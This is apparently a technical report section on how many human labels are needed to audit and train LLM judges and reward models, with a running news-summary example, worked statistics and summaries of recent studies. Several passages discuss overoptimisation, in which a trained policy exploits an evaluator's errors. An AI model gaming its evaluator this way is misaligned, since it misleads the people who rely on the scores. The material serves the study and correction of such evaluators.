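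A developer who uses one old calibration to measure progress between last month's policy and this month's runs the same risk, because these are also two different models. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. That check would have given a clear warning in biology. In mathematics the check looked reassuring, but the shared calibration still produced a confident estimate of −0.089 when the true difference was 0.003.

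### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements in a way that needs no assumptions about how the predictions go wrong. For the news service, the method takes the evaluator's average score on N unlabelled summaries and subtracts its average error on n labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr)$$

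Here f is the evaluator's score and Y is the reader's verdict. If the scores average 0.75 and the labelled sample shows that they are 0.15 too high, the estimate is 0.60. Its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n}$$

The first term is close to zero when there are many scores. The second depends on the variance of the evaluator's errors, while an estimate from human labels alone would depend on the variance of the verdicts. If the verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the errors 0.4, then 1,000 labels combined with many scores give an estimate as precise as one from about 1,560 labels alone (1,000 × (0.5/0.4)²). With only 10,000 scored summaries, and scores that have a standard deviation of 0.3, the equivalent number falls to about 1,480.

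This calculation is the same as the one for checking the average error. 256 labels are enough to estimate both the average error and the policy's true quality to within 0.05. Without the evaluator, estimating the quality that precisely would take 400 labels.

If the evaluator is so poor that its errors vary more than the verdicts do, the basic method is less precise than ignoring the evaluator and using the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ uses the labelled sample to estimate how much weight to give the evaluator's scores. The weight shrinks towards zero as the scores become less informative. With 200 labels in the pass-or-fail example, PPI++ would reduce the margin to about 0.046, compared with 0.067 for the older Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the labels only to estimate the evaluator's error rates and ignores how many of the labelled summaries the editors passed.

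Without correction, collecting more scores from a biased judge only makes a wrong answer look more certain. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested this using repeated random splits of labelled data. When the judge was substantially biased, 90% intervals based on its raw verdicts never contained the true value, while prediction-powered intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

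The guarantee requires that the labelled summaries come at random from the same source as the unlabelled ones, and that nobody has used their labels to build the evaluator. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even looking through the disagreements and rewording the judge's instructions breaks the second condition. A self-updating evaluator that trains every week on the labels from its latest check would break this condition each time.

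A label records a person's verdict on an output and doesn't depend on the evaluator's score. After an update to the evaluator alone, the news service can therefore rescore its 256 labelled summaries and measure the new average error without collecting more labels, as long as it kept the existing ones out of training. After an update to the policy, those summaries no longer represent the policy's output, and the service needs new labels. The service updates both every week, so it needs new labels mainly because the policy changes.

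### The factor-of-two limit

A better statistical method can't save many more labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider any method that combines a random sample of true verdicts with any number of a judge's verdicts and gives the right answer on average. Both kinds of verdict are yes or no. They prove that such a method can stretch the human labels by a factor of at most

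$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The factor is then at most two, however many outputs the judge scores.

Suppose 90 of 100 summaries are good and the evaluator judges 90 correctly. It could do that by passing everything, in which case its verdicts would carry no information. At best, it catches every bad summary, and all ten of its mistakes are rejections of good ones. It then rejects 20 summaries, ten good and ten bad, and only a person can tell which are which. In this best case, knowing the verdicts reduces the variance of the human labels from 0.09 to 0.05, a factor of 1.8. As the share of good summaries and the evaluator's accuracy rise together towards 100%, the best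 possible factor approaches two.

An evaluator that made only one mistake in the 100 could reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of almost ten. The maximum saving therefore depends on the ratio of the evaluator's mistakes to the policy's failures. If that ratio is ε, Dorner and colleagues put the maximum at a factor of 2/ε.

A high agreement rate doesn't avoid this problem. If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time but all its mistakes go the same way, its average score can still be 15 percentage points too high or too low. In an extreme case, each question has two possible answers, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge then ranks the models exactly backwards, because it marks those additional correct answers as wrong and so gives better models lower scores.

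In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, and on stored expert votes from MT-Bench, using a judge could at best reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of less than two. The exceptions were cases where a strong judge evaluated a much weaker model, such as Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express its uncertainty as a probability helped a little, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

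The newest models are the most likely to be better than any available judge, so the limit applies where developers would most like to save labels. It can also begin to apply during training. Suppose the news service's policy wins 75% of its comparisons and the evaluator agrees with readers on 72% of them. Because the evaluator's rate is below the policy's, the service still has to collect at least half as many human labels as it would need without an evaluator. Further training could widen the gap by raising the policy's win rate and producing new kinds of summary on which the evaluator agrees with readers less often.

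The theorem leaves room for larger savings when judging is much easier than doing the task, such as checking a reported gap in a proof or comparing a summary's figures with its article. It also assumes that people label a random sample, although Dorner and colleagues found that dividing the outputs into groups first rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half either. The theorem applies only to checking a policy's average quality, so it sets no limit on how many labels it takes to train an evaluator.

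Without human labels, a judge can sometimes rank policies but can't measure how good they are. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that pass/fail verdicts are enough for a correct ranking if the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. With three or more grades, those conditions are not enough in general. Overoptimisation violates the requirement of equal error rates, because it raises the judge's error rate for the policy trained against that judge.

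### Small samples in practice

Some recent work uses far fewer than 256 labels, but not always for the same job. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds an evaluator from a small set of human ratings. A language model proposes criteria, the method adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing measures, and a regression chooses and weights the ones that best predict the ratings. The team varied the number of ratings from 5 to 640 for chatbot answers and code suggestions, and up to 160 for simplified sentences. Performance levelled off at about 80 ratings on all three.

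That plateau shows when this method stops learning from more ratings, not whether the resulting evaluator is accurate. Ryan and colleagues measured the Kendall correlation between the evaluator's ranking of outputs and people's, which is 1 if the rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. In the main comparison it was 0.34 for chatbot answers, 0.32 for simplified sentences and 0.15 for code suggestions. Their method also has little to learn from ratings, since language models and existing measures do most of the judging. Gao's reward models, which had to learn the whole task from labels, needed far more of them.

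With 80 fresh labels, the news service could estimate its evaluator's average error only to within 0.09. It couldn't reuse the 80 ratings used to build the evaluator, because the regression was already fitted to them.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison and sets a minimum of 15. These numbers come from simulations of when the statistical methods can be trusted, and a trustworthy interval can still be wide. The value of adding a judge follows from

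$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)}$$

where n is the number of human labels and N the number of outputs that the judge has scored. At ρ² = 0.4, the simulations gave the equivalent of about one and a half times as many labels. Below 0.2, the judge was hardly worth using. Even if 30 labels did the work of 50, the margin for an evenly divided verdict would be 0.14.

A small sample can still expose a large bias. Arawjo constructs an example with simulated ratings, comparing two versions of a writing assistant on 60 items. The new version's answers are shorter and truly 1.5 points better out of 25, but the judge favours long answers and scores the new version 0.08 points lower. Correcting the scores with 15 labels per version gives the new version a lead of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the labels had looked excellent before the correction,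 at 0.83 out of 1.

In the simulations with graded scores, uncorrected judges produced the most false discoveries when agreement was high, between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that when a judge's scores contain little random noise, even a small, consistent bias can produce a statistically significant difference.

Published checks vary in size and in the conclusions they can support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests a judge of code quality on 54 items. Experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, which the paper acknowledges is a weakness. Even if the model's labels had a squared correlation of 0.5 with the experts' scores, the 54 items would provide only about as much information as 23 human labels.

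*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) used 504 human labels to choose between two judges of financial answers. The judges disagreed on 252 of 3,000 answers. One author labelled all of these, plus 252 answers on which the judges agreed. After weighting, the author agreed with one judge on 91.4% of verdicts and with the other on 90.0%. A random sample of 504 answers would have included only about 42 disagreements, too few to separate judges that close. Switching judges raised the absolute scores by 4 to 15 points, but the paper's main comparisons kept their direction and remained significant.

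### Subgroups and rare failures

An average takes relatively few labels because every label contributes to the same number, but it can hide errors that cancel. The evaluator might overrate sports summaries by 0.10, underrate medical ones by the same amount, and have an average error of zero. If the service divides its 256 labels equally among eight topics, each topic gets 32 labels and a margin of 0.14, so the service could easily miss both errors. Checking every topic to within 0.05 takes 256 labels per topic.

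| What the service wants to know | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Average error, to within 0.05 | 256 |
| The same for each of eight topics | 2,048 |
| The same for a topic that makes up 2% of a random sample | 12,800 |
| Whether a failure that affects 1 summary in 1,000 occurs at all (95% chance of seeing one) | about 3,000 |
| How often that failure occurs, to within half its true rate | about 16,000 |

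The number of groups grows quickly. Eight topics, three lengths and two kinds of reader make 48 combinations, so 256 labels would leave about five for each. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes the same problem for developers who combine several judges. A table with a separate correction for every pattern of verdicts helps only when its cells have enough labels, and on current benchmarks simpler ways of combining the verdicts often capture most of the useful information. With few labels, the service would also do better to correct for one or two features it has reason to suspect, such as length.

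Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If the evaluator were perfectly calibrated on 20 topics, about one would still show an average error more than two standard errors from zero by chance. The service could treat such a result as a reason to collect new labels on that topic, not as proof of a fault.

The average is almost useless for rare failures. If editors find no invented quotation in 256 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or over 100 invented quotations in 10,000 summaries. If a failure affects a share r of summaries, the service needs about 3/r random labels for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Measuring the rate to within half its true value takes about 16/r labels, because the service needs to find roughly 16 cases.

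The evaluator's scores do little to reduce these numbers when people label a random sample. Suppose 1% of summaries contain an invented quotation, and the evaluator catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It judges about 95% of summaries correctly, while the policy succeeds on 99%, so the factor-of-two limit applies. In this case the scores reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of only about 1.15, because false alarms greatly outnumber real failures.

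Those flags can still help people decide which summaries to read. Out of 10,000 summaries, the evaluator would flag 585, of which 90 would contain an invented quotation. An editor who read only flagged summaries would find an invented quotation in one of every six or seven, compared with one in a hundred if she picked summaries at random. But she would never see the ten summaries with invented quotations among the 9,415 that the evaluator passed.

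## Which items people should label and how training should use them

Which summaries people should label depends on how the service will use the labels, because reading flagged summaries finds faults but can't show how common they are. The service needs some labels to train the evaluator and others to check it, and it has to keep the two sets separate.

### Training labels and audit labels

Suppose the evaluator gives a summary 0.73 and a reader rejects it for a wrong date, so the error is 0.73. The service adds the label to its training data, and after the next update the evaluator gives the same summary 0.10. The evaluator may have learned to detect wrong dates, or it may only have learned to give this one summary a low score. The score would fall in either case. To find out which happened, the service needs another summary with a wrong date, and a label for it that the evaluator has never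 trained on.

Using a label to choose between versions of an evaluator also makes it unfit for measuring the chosen version's accuracy. Suppose the service trains 20 versions, each of which would agree with readers on 70% of all comparisons, and tests them on the same 256 labels. If their chance errors are unrelated, the highest-scoring version will agree with about 75% of those labels by luck. It would agree with only about 70% of 256 new labels. Audit labels must therefore play no part in choosing a model, even if no model trains on them.

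Labels can leak into training in less obvious ways. A labelled example in an LLM judge's instructions is a form of training data. Two summaries of the same article share facts, so the service should assign all summaries of an article to either training or audit. For a similar reason, Liu and colleagues deleted any training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a prompt in their test sets.

Keeping audit labels separate from training labels reduces the training data less than it seems to, because the service can train on audit labels once the audit is finished. Labels already used for training can't be used in a later audit. Out of 1,300 labels a quarter, the service could hold back 256 for the audit and train on the other 1,044. When the next quarter's audit labels arrive, it can add the old 256 to the training data.

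### Random and targeted selection

Targeted selection finds more faults than random selection, but it also makes faults look more common than they are. In the earlier example, the evaluator flagged 585 of 10,000 summaries, including 90 of the 100 with invented quotations. Suppose editors read 200 flagged summaries and 200 unflagged ones. They would find about 31 invented quotations among the flagged summaries and probably none among the others, while a random sample of 400 would contain about four. But the rate in the targeted sample would be about 7.8%, nearly eight times the true rate of 1%.

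The service can correct for this by weighting. Each flagged summary that the editors read represents 2.9 flagged summaries, and each unflagged one represents 47. The 31 cases then imply about 91 invented quotations in 10,000, or 0.9%. If the editors found one more case, this time among the unflagged summaries, the estimate would jump to 138. Weighting removes the bias only if every summary had a known chance of selection, and even then the estimate of how many failures the evaluator misses remains very uncertain.

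Training labels don't have to represent all outputs, so targeted selection suits them better, but it can still distort what the evaluator learns. If the service labels long summaries only when they look suspicious, most of the long summaries it labels will be bad, and the evaluator may learn to penalise length itself.

### The age of the outputs and of the items

The current policy's outputs show which of the evaluator's errors the policy is exploiting now. Older outputs can't show that, but they can show whether the evaluator has lost an ability it used to have. For example, if the policy has stopped writing one-sentence summaries, checking current outputs won't show that the evaluator can no longer score them, and the people running the service won't find out until the policy writes them again.

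The service also has to decide whether to reuse the same labelled items. If the evaluator scores the same 256 summaries in January and June, much of the chance variation cancels. With a correlation of 0.9 between a summary's errors in the two months, the change in average error has a margin of 0.02, compared with 0.07 for two separate samples. But a fixed set leaves out anything the policy has started doing since the set was chosen, and it is more likely to leak into training the longer the service uses it. The change in error on the fixed set can also be larger than the change on the summaries the policy now writes.

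| Items | What they reveal | Bias or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The average error | Few examples of rare faults |
| Targeted | Where the evaluator fails | Faults look too common unless weighted |
| Old outputs | Abilities the evaluator has lost | Newly exploited errors are missing |
| Current outputs | Errors the policy exploits now | A change may come from the policy or the evaluator |
| Fixed | Small changes in the evaluator | They age and can leak into training |
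| Renewed | Accuracy at the time of the check | Each new sample adds chance variation |

An audit needs a random sample of the current policy's outputs, renewed over time, plus a small fixed set of items. For training, the service can mix old and current outputs and choose many of them for their difficulty.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 used human labels

Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward-V2, the family of reward models that SAVE and J-Zero later drew on, by concentrating a small number of human labels where the evaluator was weak. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Language models had written at least some of the text in over 99% of the pairs, and many of the labels were unreliable.

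For the pairs in the first stage, language models described the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from an answer, and how to judge this particular case. That stage then ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

1. People label some of the pairs. They see the description and may use search engines and language models, but they have to make the decision themselves. These are the gold labels.
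2. A reward model trains on silver labels, which language models produce. The team keeps the version that is most accurate on the gold pairs.
3. The team finds gold pairs on which this reward model is wrong or unsure, and retrieves similar pairs from the unverified pool.
4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs and combine their verdicts. Their instructions include similar gold pairs as examples. The results become silver labels for the next round.

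The number of pairs to retrieve depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

When the reward model gets a human-labelled pair wrong, language models label eight similar pairs. They label four if it gets the pair right with a probability of 0.6, and one if the probability is 0.95. The human labels therefore determine where the language models do most of their labelling.

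In the later stage, the team processed tens of millions of pairs without any new human labels. It trained a "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. One filter kept an existing label only if it matched the output of the gold model and that of either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. In all, the later stage kept 26 million pairs. The team also reversed the labels of rejected pairs, and adding these pairs to the training data raised the largest model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

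People then made new judgments on random samples of the results. They agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When the team filtered with two of its older reward models instead, the figures were 71% and 60%.

The paper doesn't give an exact number of human labels. It reports fewer than 500,000 fully human-verified pairs, but it also reports that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to about 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a percent of the 26 million. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, 100,000 labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000.

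### What the human labels contributed

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the team's starting reward model. With filtering, 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the eight rounds without human guidance, using only language models and the current reward model to filter the pairs. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

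| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without people | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered without people, plus reversed labels | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points by the eighth round, or 8.5 when both procedures also used reversed labels. After one round, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points. Showing the models similar gold examples added another 0.9 points, and human filtering did better than either approach.

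How people judged the answers made a large difference. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw the task description, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. Only the largest gain is clearly more than noise, because the three groups labelled different pairs, and the choice of pairs alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. Quick human labels made without these aids may be hardly more useful than a model's labels.

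These labels are therefore only loosely "human". Annotators working without language models agreed with the gold labels on 81% of objective choices, while language models given retrieved gold examples agreed on 93%. This doesn't show that the models judged better, because people had used similar models to produce the gold labels. An error shared by those models could enter the gold labels and make the models look more accurate than they are.

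The gold labels couldn't also serve as audit labels either, because the team used them to choose between versions, find weak spots, provide examples for the language models and train the gold reward model. For checks after each round, the team kept a separate set of human labels that had no influence on the procedure, as an audit set requires. On a held-out set of human preferences, the largest final model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

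Two features of the project limit what the news service can learn from it. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial choices and discarded pairs they couldn't decide, which made the labels cleaner but left out many of the close calls about tone and emphasis that editors argue over. The pairs also came from existing datasets, and no policy was trained against the reward model during the eight rounds. The experiments therefore show how to build a good evaluator from few human labels, but not how long those labels stay useful once a policy starts to exploit the evaluator.

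### Searching for a reward model's own failures

Retrieval of this kind finds pairs that resemble known errors. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for errors missing from the existing data. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model's own scores to generate answers that the model will misjudge.

The search starts from a policy trained on stored human preferences, which should write good answers. At each step the policy proposes likely next words, and the method picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with an undeservedly low score. To find the opposite error, the method uses a policy trained on reversed preferences, which writes bad answers, and picks words that raise their scores. The search has found a failure if the reward model ranks a new good answer below the original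 bad one, or a new bad answer above the original good one.

Pathmanathan and Huang began with the 5% of training pairs that the reward model got right with the most confidence, because their earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. Liu and colleagues had focused on pairs that their model got wrong. A developer could use both kinds, since a model can be right about an answer and still misjudge a slightly different version of it.

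The team added the corrected failures to the original data and trained a new reward model. For Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, they added 4,253 pairs to the original 42,537. They then tested the new reward models on answers that a language model had altered by adding extra words, or by repeating, misspelling or capitalising harmful phrases. The new models were more robust to these changes, with an average improvement of 35% to 45%, although they did slightly worse on capitalisation. On ordinary pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% in the Anthropic collection and from 68.8% to 67.0% in a safety collection called BeaverTails. Each test used 512 pairs, so chance could explain both falls.

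No person checked whether the generated answers were good or bad. Each answer's label depended on which policy had written it, and two language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, assessed how often those labels were right. The policies and the reward model had learned from the same stored preferences. If those preferences favour long answers, the "good" policy will write long answers, and the search may never produce the short, good answer that would expose the bias.

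Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting human preferences on the generated examples. The news service could generate 50 summaries that its editors should like but its evaluator scores low, then ask the editors whether they like each one. If they liked most of them, the service would have found a fault in the evaluator that a random sample of 50 might easily miss, and would have labels to correct it.

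### How much human data training must retain

After a correction, a self-updating evaluator goes back to training on its own verdicts, and its bias can return. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much human data it takes to keep the bias low.

Let b be the amount by which the evaluator overrates the policy's summaries. Each round of self-labelling adds a further bias δ, and the human data in the training mix then remove a fraction α of the total:

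$$b_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)(b_t + \delta)$$

The bias stops changing when $b_{t+1} = b_t$, which gives

$$b^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\delta}{\alpha}$$

The table shows what happens to an evaluator that starts with no bias and gains 0.01 a round.

| Pull of human data, α | Bias after 4 rounds | Bias after 10 rounds | Final bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.100 | Grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.059 | 0.09 |
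| 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

A modest amount of human data makes the bias level off instead of continuing to grow. But after four rounds, the biases at α = 0 and α = 0.1 still differ by only 0.009, so a short experiment could easily miss this effect. The service can also calculate the pull it needs from the largest bias it will tolerate, B, using α = δ/(B + δ). To keep the bias at 0.05, α has to be about 0.17.

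The model makes several assumptions:

- **α is the pull of the human data, not their share of the labels.** If a tenth of the labels come from people, α could be well above or below 0.1, depending on which items they cover and how much weight training gives them.
- **The human labels are right on average.** If they have a bias h of their own, the evaluator settles at h + (1 − α)δ/α.
- **The labels apply to what the policy writes now.** Stored labels lose their pull as the policy moves away from the outputs they cover.
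- **Bias is a single number.** The model can't represent opposite errors on different topics.
- **Every round adds the same δ.**

The constant δ is the least realistic assumption when a policy trains against the evaluator, because a larger bias gives the policy more to exploit. Suppose each round of self-labelling also enlarges the existing bias by 10%, so that $b_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)(1.1\,b_t + \delta)$. With α = 0.1, the bias settles at 0.90 instead of 0.09, which would make a score between 0 and 1 meaningless. If α is below 0.091, the bias never settles. With this kind of feedback, a little human data may not be enough, and the minimum depends on how quickly the policy amplifies errors.

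### Theorems about self-consuming loops

Researchers have proved that similar thresholds are sufficient for stability in self-consuming training loops, in which a model retrains on its own or another model's outputs. Their theorems cover models that generate text or images, not evaluators, so they are only indirect evidence of how an evaluator would behave.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, study a model that writes K outputs, from which a person picks a favourite. The next version trains on a mixture of these favourites and a fixed reference, which can be real data or the original model's outputs. If α is the reference's share of the mixture, the process converges whenever

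$$\alpha > \frac{K-1}{K}$$

More than half of the mixture has to come from the reference when people choose between two outputs, and more than three quarters when they choose among four. Each round then multiplies the distance from the final state by at most K(1 − α), where K is the number of outputs and α is the reference's share of the mixture. With two outputs and α = 0.6, this bound is 0.8.

A share below one half might also work, but whether the process would converge is an open question. If people could choose from an unlimited number of outputs, any positive share would be enough under some further conditions. The requirement of one half may therefore come from the method of proof rather than a real limit.

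Without any reference (α = 0), the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward. If other outputs are nearly as good, a small error in the reward can make the model converge on a completely different set. For instance, if readers like two styles of summary almost equally, a slight bias could decide which one takes over. Zhao and colleagues show that the damage is limited above the threshold. With two outputs and α = 0.6, an error of 0.1 in the reward can shift at most 10% of the model's output distribution, however many rounds follow. At α = 0.75, the limit is 2.5%.

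These theorems assume more human input than α measures, because people pick the favourites in every round, whereas a self-updating evaluator makes those choices itself. The reference also improves stability even if it contains no human data, so a loop can be stable and still keep the original model's faults.

An evaluator and a policy shape each other's training, which makes them more like the pair of models in Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. Those models train on a mixture of real data, each other's outputs and outputs that people have selected. They converge if both use a large enough share of real data, and how large depends on how strongly each model reacts to changes in its data. The final result then differs from training on real data alone by an amount at most proportional to the share of synthetic data. The simple mixing model behaves the same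 way when α is close to 1, since (1 − α)δ/α is then nearly (1 − α)δ. The proof assumes a mathematically convenient training loss that neural networks generally don't have.

More human selection doesn't always help such a pair of models. In an experiment with two image generators, colour formulas selected images in place of people, one favouring warm images and the other cool ones. Adding 2,000 selected images to the warm model's 8,000 training images raised its score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it when the share was larger. Zhang, Wei and Zhang also construct a case in which the selected data would move a model in the right direction on their own, but feedback between the models reverses their effect.

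The news service could make the same mistake by adding labels from its social media team, who want summaries that attract clicks. This would raise the share of human data but make the evaluator worse at predicting what readers of the full site prefer.

### Keeping old labels and adding new ones

Wolf and colleagues trained an evaluator and a policy in turn for four rounds to test how to combine labels from different rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the human. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 requests twice, the simulated human chose between the two answers to each request, and the team trained a new 70-million-parameter evaluator. They compared training it on the newest 1,000 labels, on 1,000 labels sampled from all rounds, and on every label so far.

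Pooling every label worked best, especially when the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. Some of that advantage must come from having more labels, because by the fourth round the pooled set had 4,000 and the others had 1,000 each. Comparing sets of equal size is a fairer test of whether old labels are worth keeping, and a mixture of old and new labels did only slightly better than the same number of new ones. The service has already paid for its old labels, so it should keep them, but it shouldn't expect them to replace new ones.

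All three methods were much better than stopping after one round. When a policy moved very far from its starting point, its true quality on the simulated human's scale fell below zero after training against the first evaluator, but stayed positive after four rounds. Averaging the evaluators from different rounds, or combining their scores, didn't beat using the latest one. With a larger evaluator of 160 million parameters, however, combining scores worked almost as well as pooling the labels.

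The simple mixing model can't explain why some overoptimisation remained even with pooled labels. Every label in the study came from the simulated human, which corresponds to α = 1, where the model predicts no bias. The model leaves out a delay that exists even when all the labels are human. People label what the policy wrote before the evaluator was updated, and the policy then trains against the new evaluator and writes something else.

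## Kinds of drift and how to detect them

Suppose the news service's evaluator overrated the policy's summaries by an average of 0.02 in January and 0.15 in June. The evaluator may have changed, since it retrains every week. The policy may have started to write summaries that even the January evaluator would have overrated. Or readers may have become harder to please. Retraining the evaluator on its old labels might fix the first problem but not the other two, so the service needs to know how much each change contributed.

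### Evaluator, outputs or human standard

The service can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time, if it kept the January summaries and their labels. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Evaluator | Summaries | Readers' verdicts | Average error | Change and its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | 0.02 | |
| June | January | January | 0.06 | +0.04, evaluator |
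| June | January | June | 0.05 | −0.01, human standard |
| June | June | June | 0.15 | +0.10, outputs |

The third and fourth rows need new human labels, but the second does not. Without the third, the service would misclassify a change in readers' standards as a change in the outputs.

The changes are harder to separate when they interact. If a June update to the evaluator created a fault and the policy then learned to exploit it, most of the damage appears in the last row, although the update caused it. The service could check for this by having the January evaluator score the June summaries too, so it should keep a copy of each old version.

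A frozen evaluator can lose accuracy when the outputs it judges change, even if they don't come from a policy trained against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) divided nine language models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. LLM judges saw two answers by the same model, one right and one wrong according to an answer key, and had to pick the right one. The team trained nine judges on the weaker models' answers, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods, and all nine were less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Retraining on those answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points.

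Unfamiliarity is a more likely explanation for the loss than difficulty, because eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on them than on the weaker models' answers. The human standard can't explain the loss either, because the labels came from an answer key. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training. The error of the news service's evaluator could therefore grow when a new subject enters the news, even if neither model has been retrained.

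### Three changes in the evaluator's scale

When the evaluator itself has changed, the right repair depends on how its scores moved. Here an old version and three possible new versions score the same five summaries.

| Summary | Old version | All scores shift | The order changes | Scores bunch together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
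| D | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A uniform shift is easy to repair by subtracting 0.10. For some purposes it doesn't need repair, since A still beats B by the same amount, but if the service publishes everything above 0.65, C now passes. When the order changes, subtraction won't help, and the service has to score old and new summaries with the same version of the evaluator before comparing them. When the scores bunch together, the evaluator no longer distinguishes good summaries from bad ones, so a policy trained on its scores gets no signal about what to improve. A chart of average scores would show only the shift, which does the least harm.

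*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* describes the three changes with one formula. The score that version v of a judge gives to item x is

$$s_v(x) = g_v\bigl(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\bigr)$$

where z(x) lists how well the item does on each criterion, w gives the weight of each criterion, b is a fixed offset and g converts the total into a score. A change in b moves every total by the same amount, a change in w can reverse the order, and a flatter g bunches the scores together.

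Suppose the evaluator weights accuracy at 0.7 and readability at 0.3, and an update swaps the two weights. A summary with 0.60 on both criteria scores 0.60 before and after. A summary with 0.75 for accuracy and 0.25 for readability drops from 0.60 to 0.40. Because the two summaries had the same old score, no formula that uses only the old score can produce both new scores.

### What happened when developers' newer models became the judge

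The same study looked for these changes in three pairs of successive open models. Each model scored research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions with stored human reviews. The proposals, the instructions and each model's weights stayed fixed, so any change in the scores had to come from replacing the judge. The study used 48 proposals as anchors, of which 12 were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. It then compared the anchor results with results on a larger pool of other proposals, 220 for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

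The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. The last two columns describe the larger pool, with Kendall correlations between the old and new rankings.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on the pool | Correlation of rankings | Tied pairs under the new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 26% |
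| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 86% |

The study set out to test the common belief that newer judges are stricter, and these results refute it as a general rule.

Qwen's scores mostly shifted between the two versions. The versions' rankings correlated at 0.61, but when each version scored the pool twice, its two rankings correlated at only about 0.7. A straight-line correction fitted on 40 or more proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average shift, but a line fitted on the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved.

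Gemma's shift was 0.30 on the anchors but 0.11 on proposals outside them, and the 95% interval for the second figure includes zero. This second average is small because large shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. The new Gemma was 0.80 stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third, and 0.43 more lenient on the best third. The average depends heavily on how many weak proposals the set contains, so anchors can misstate the size of a shift even when they come from the same collection.

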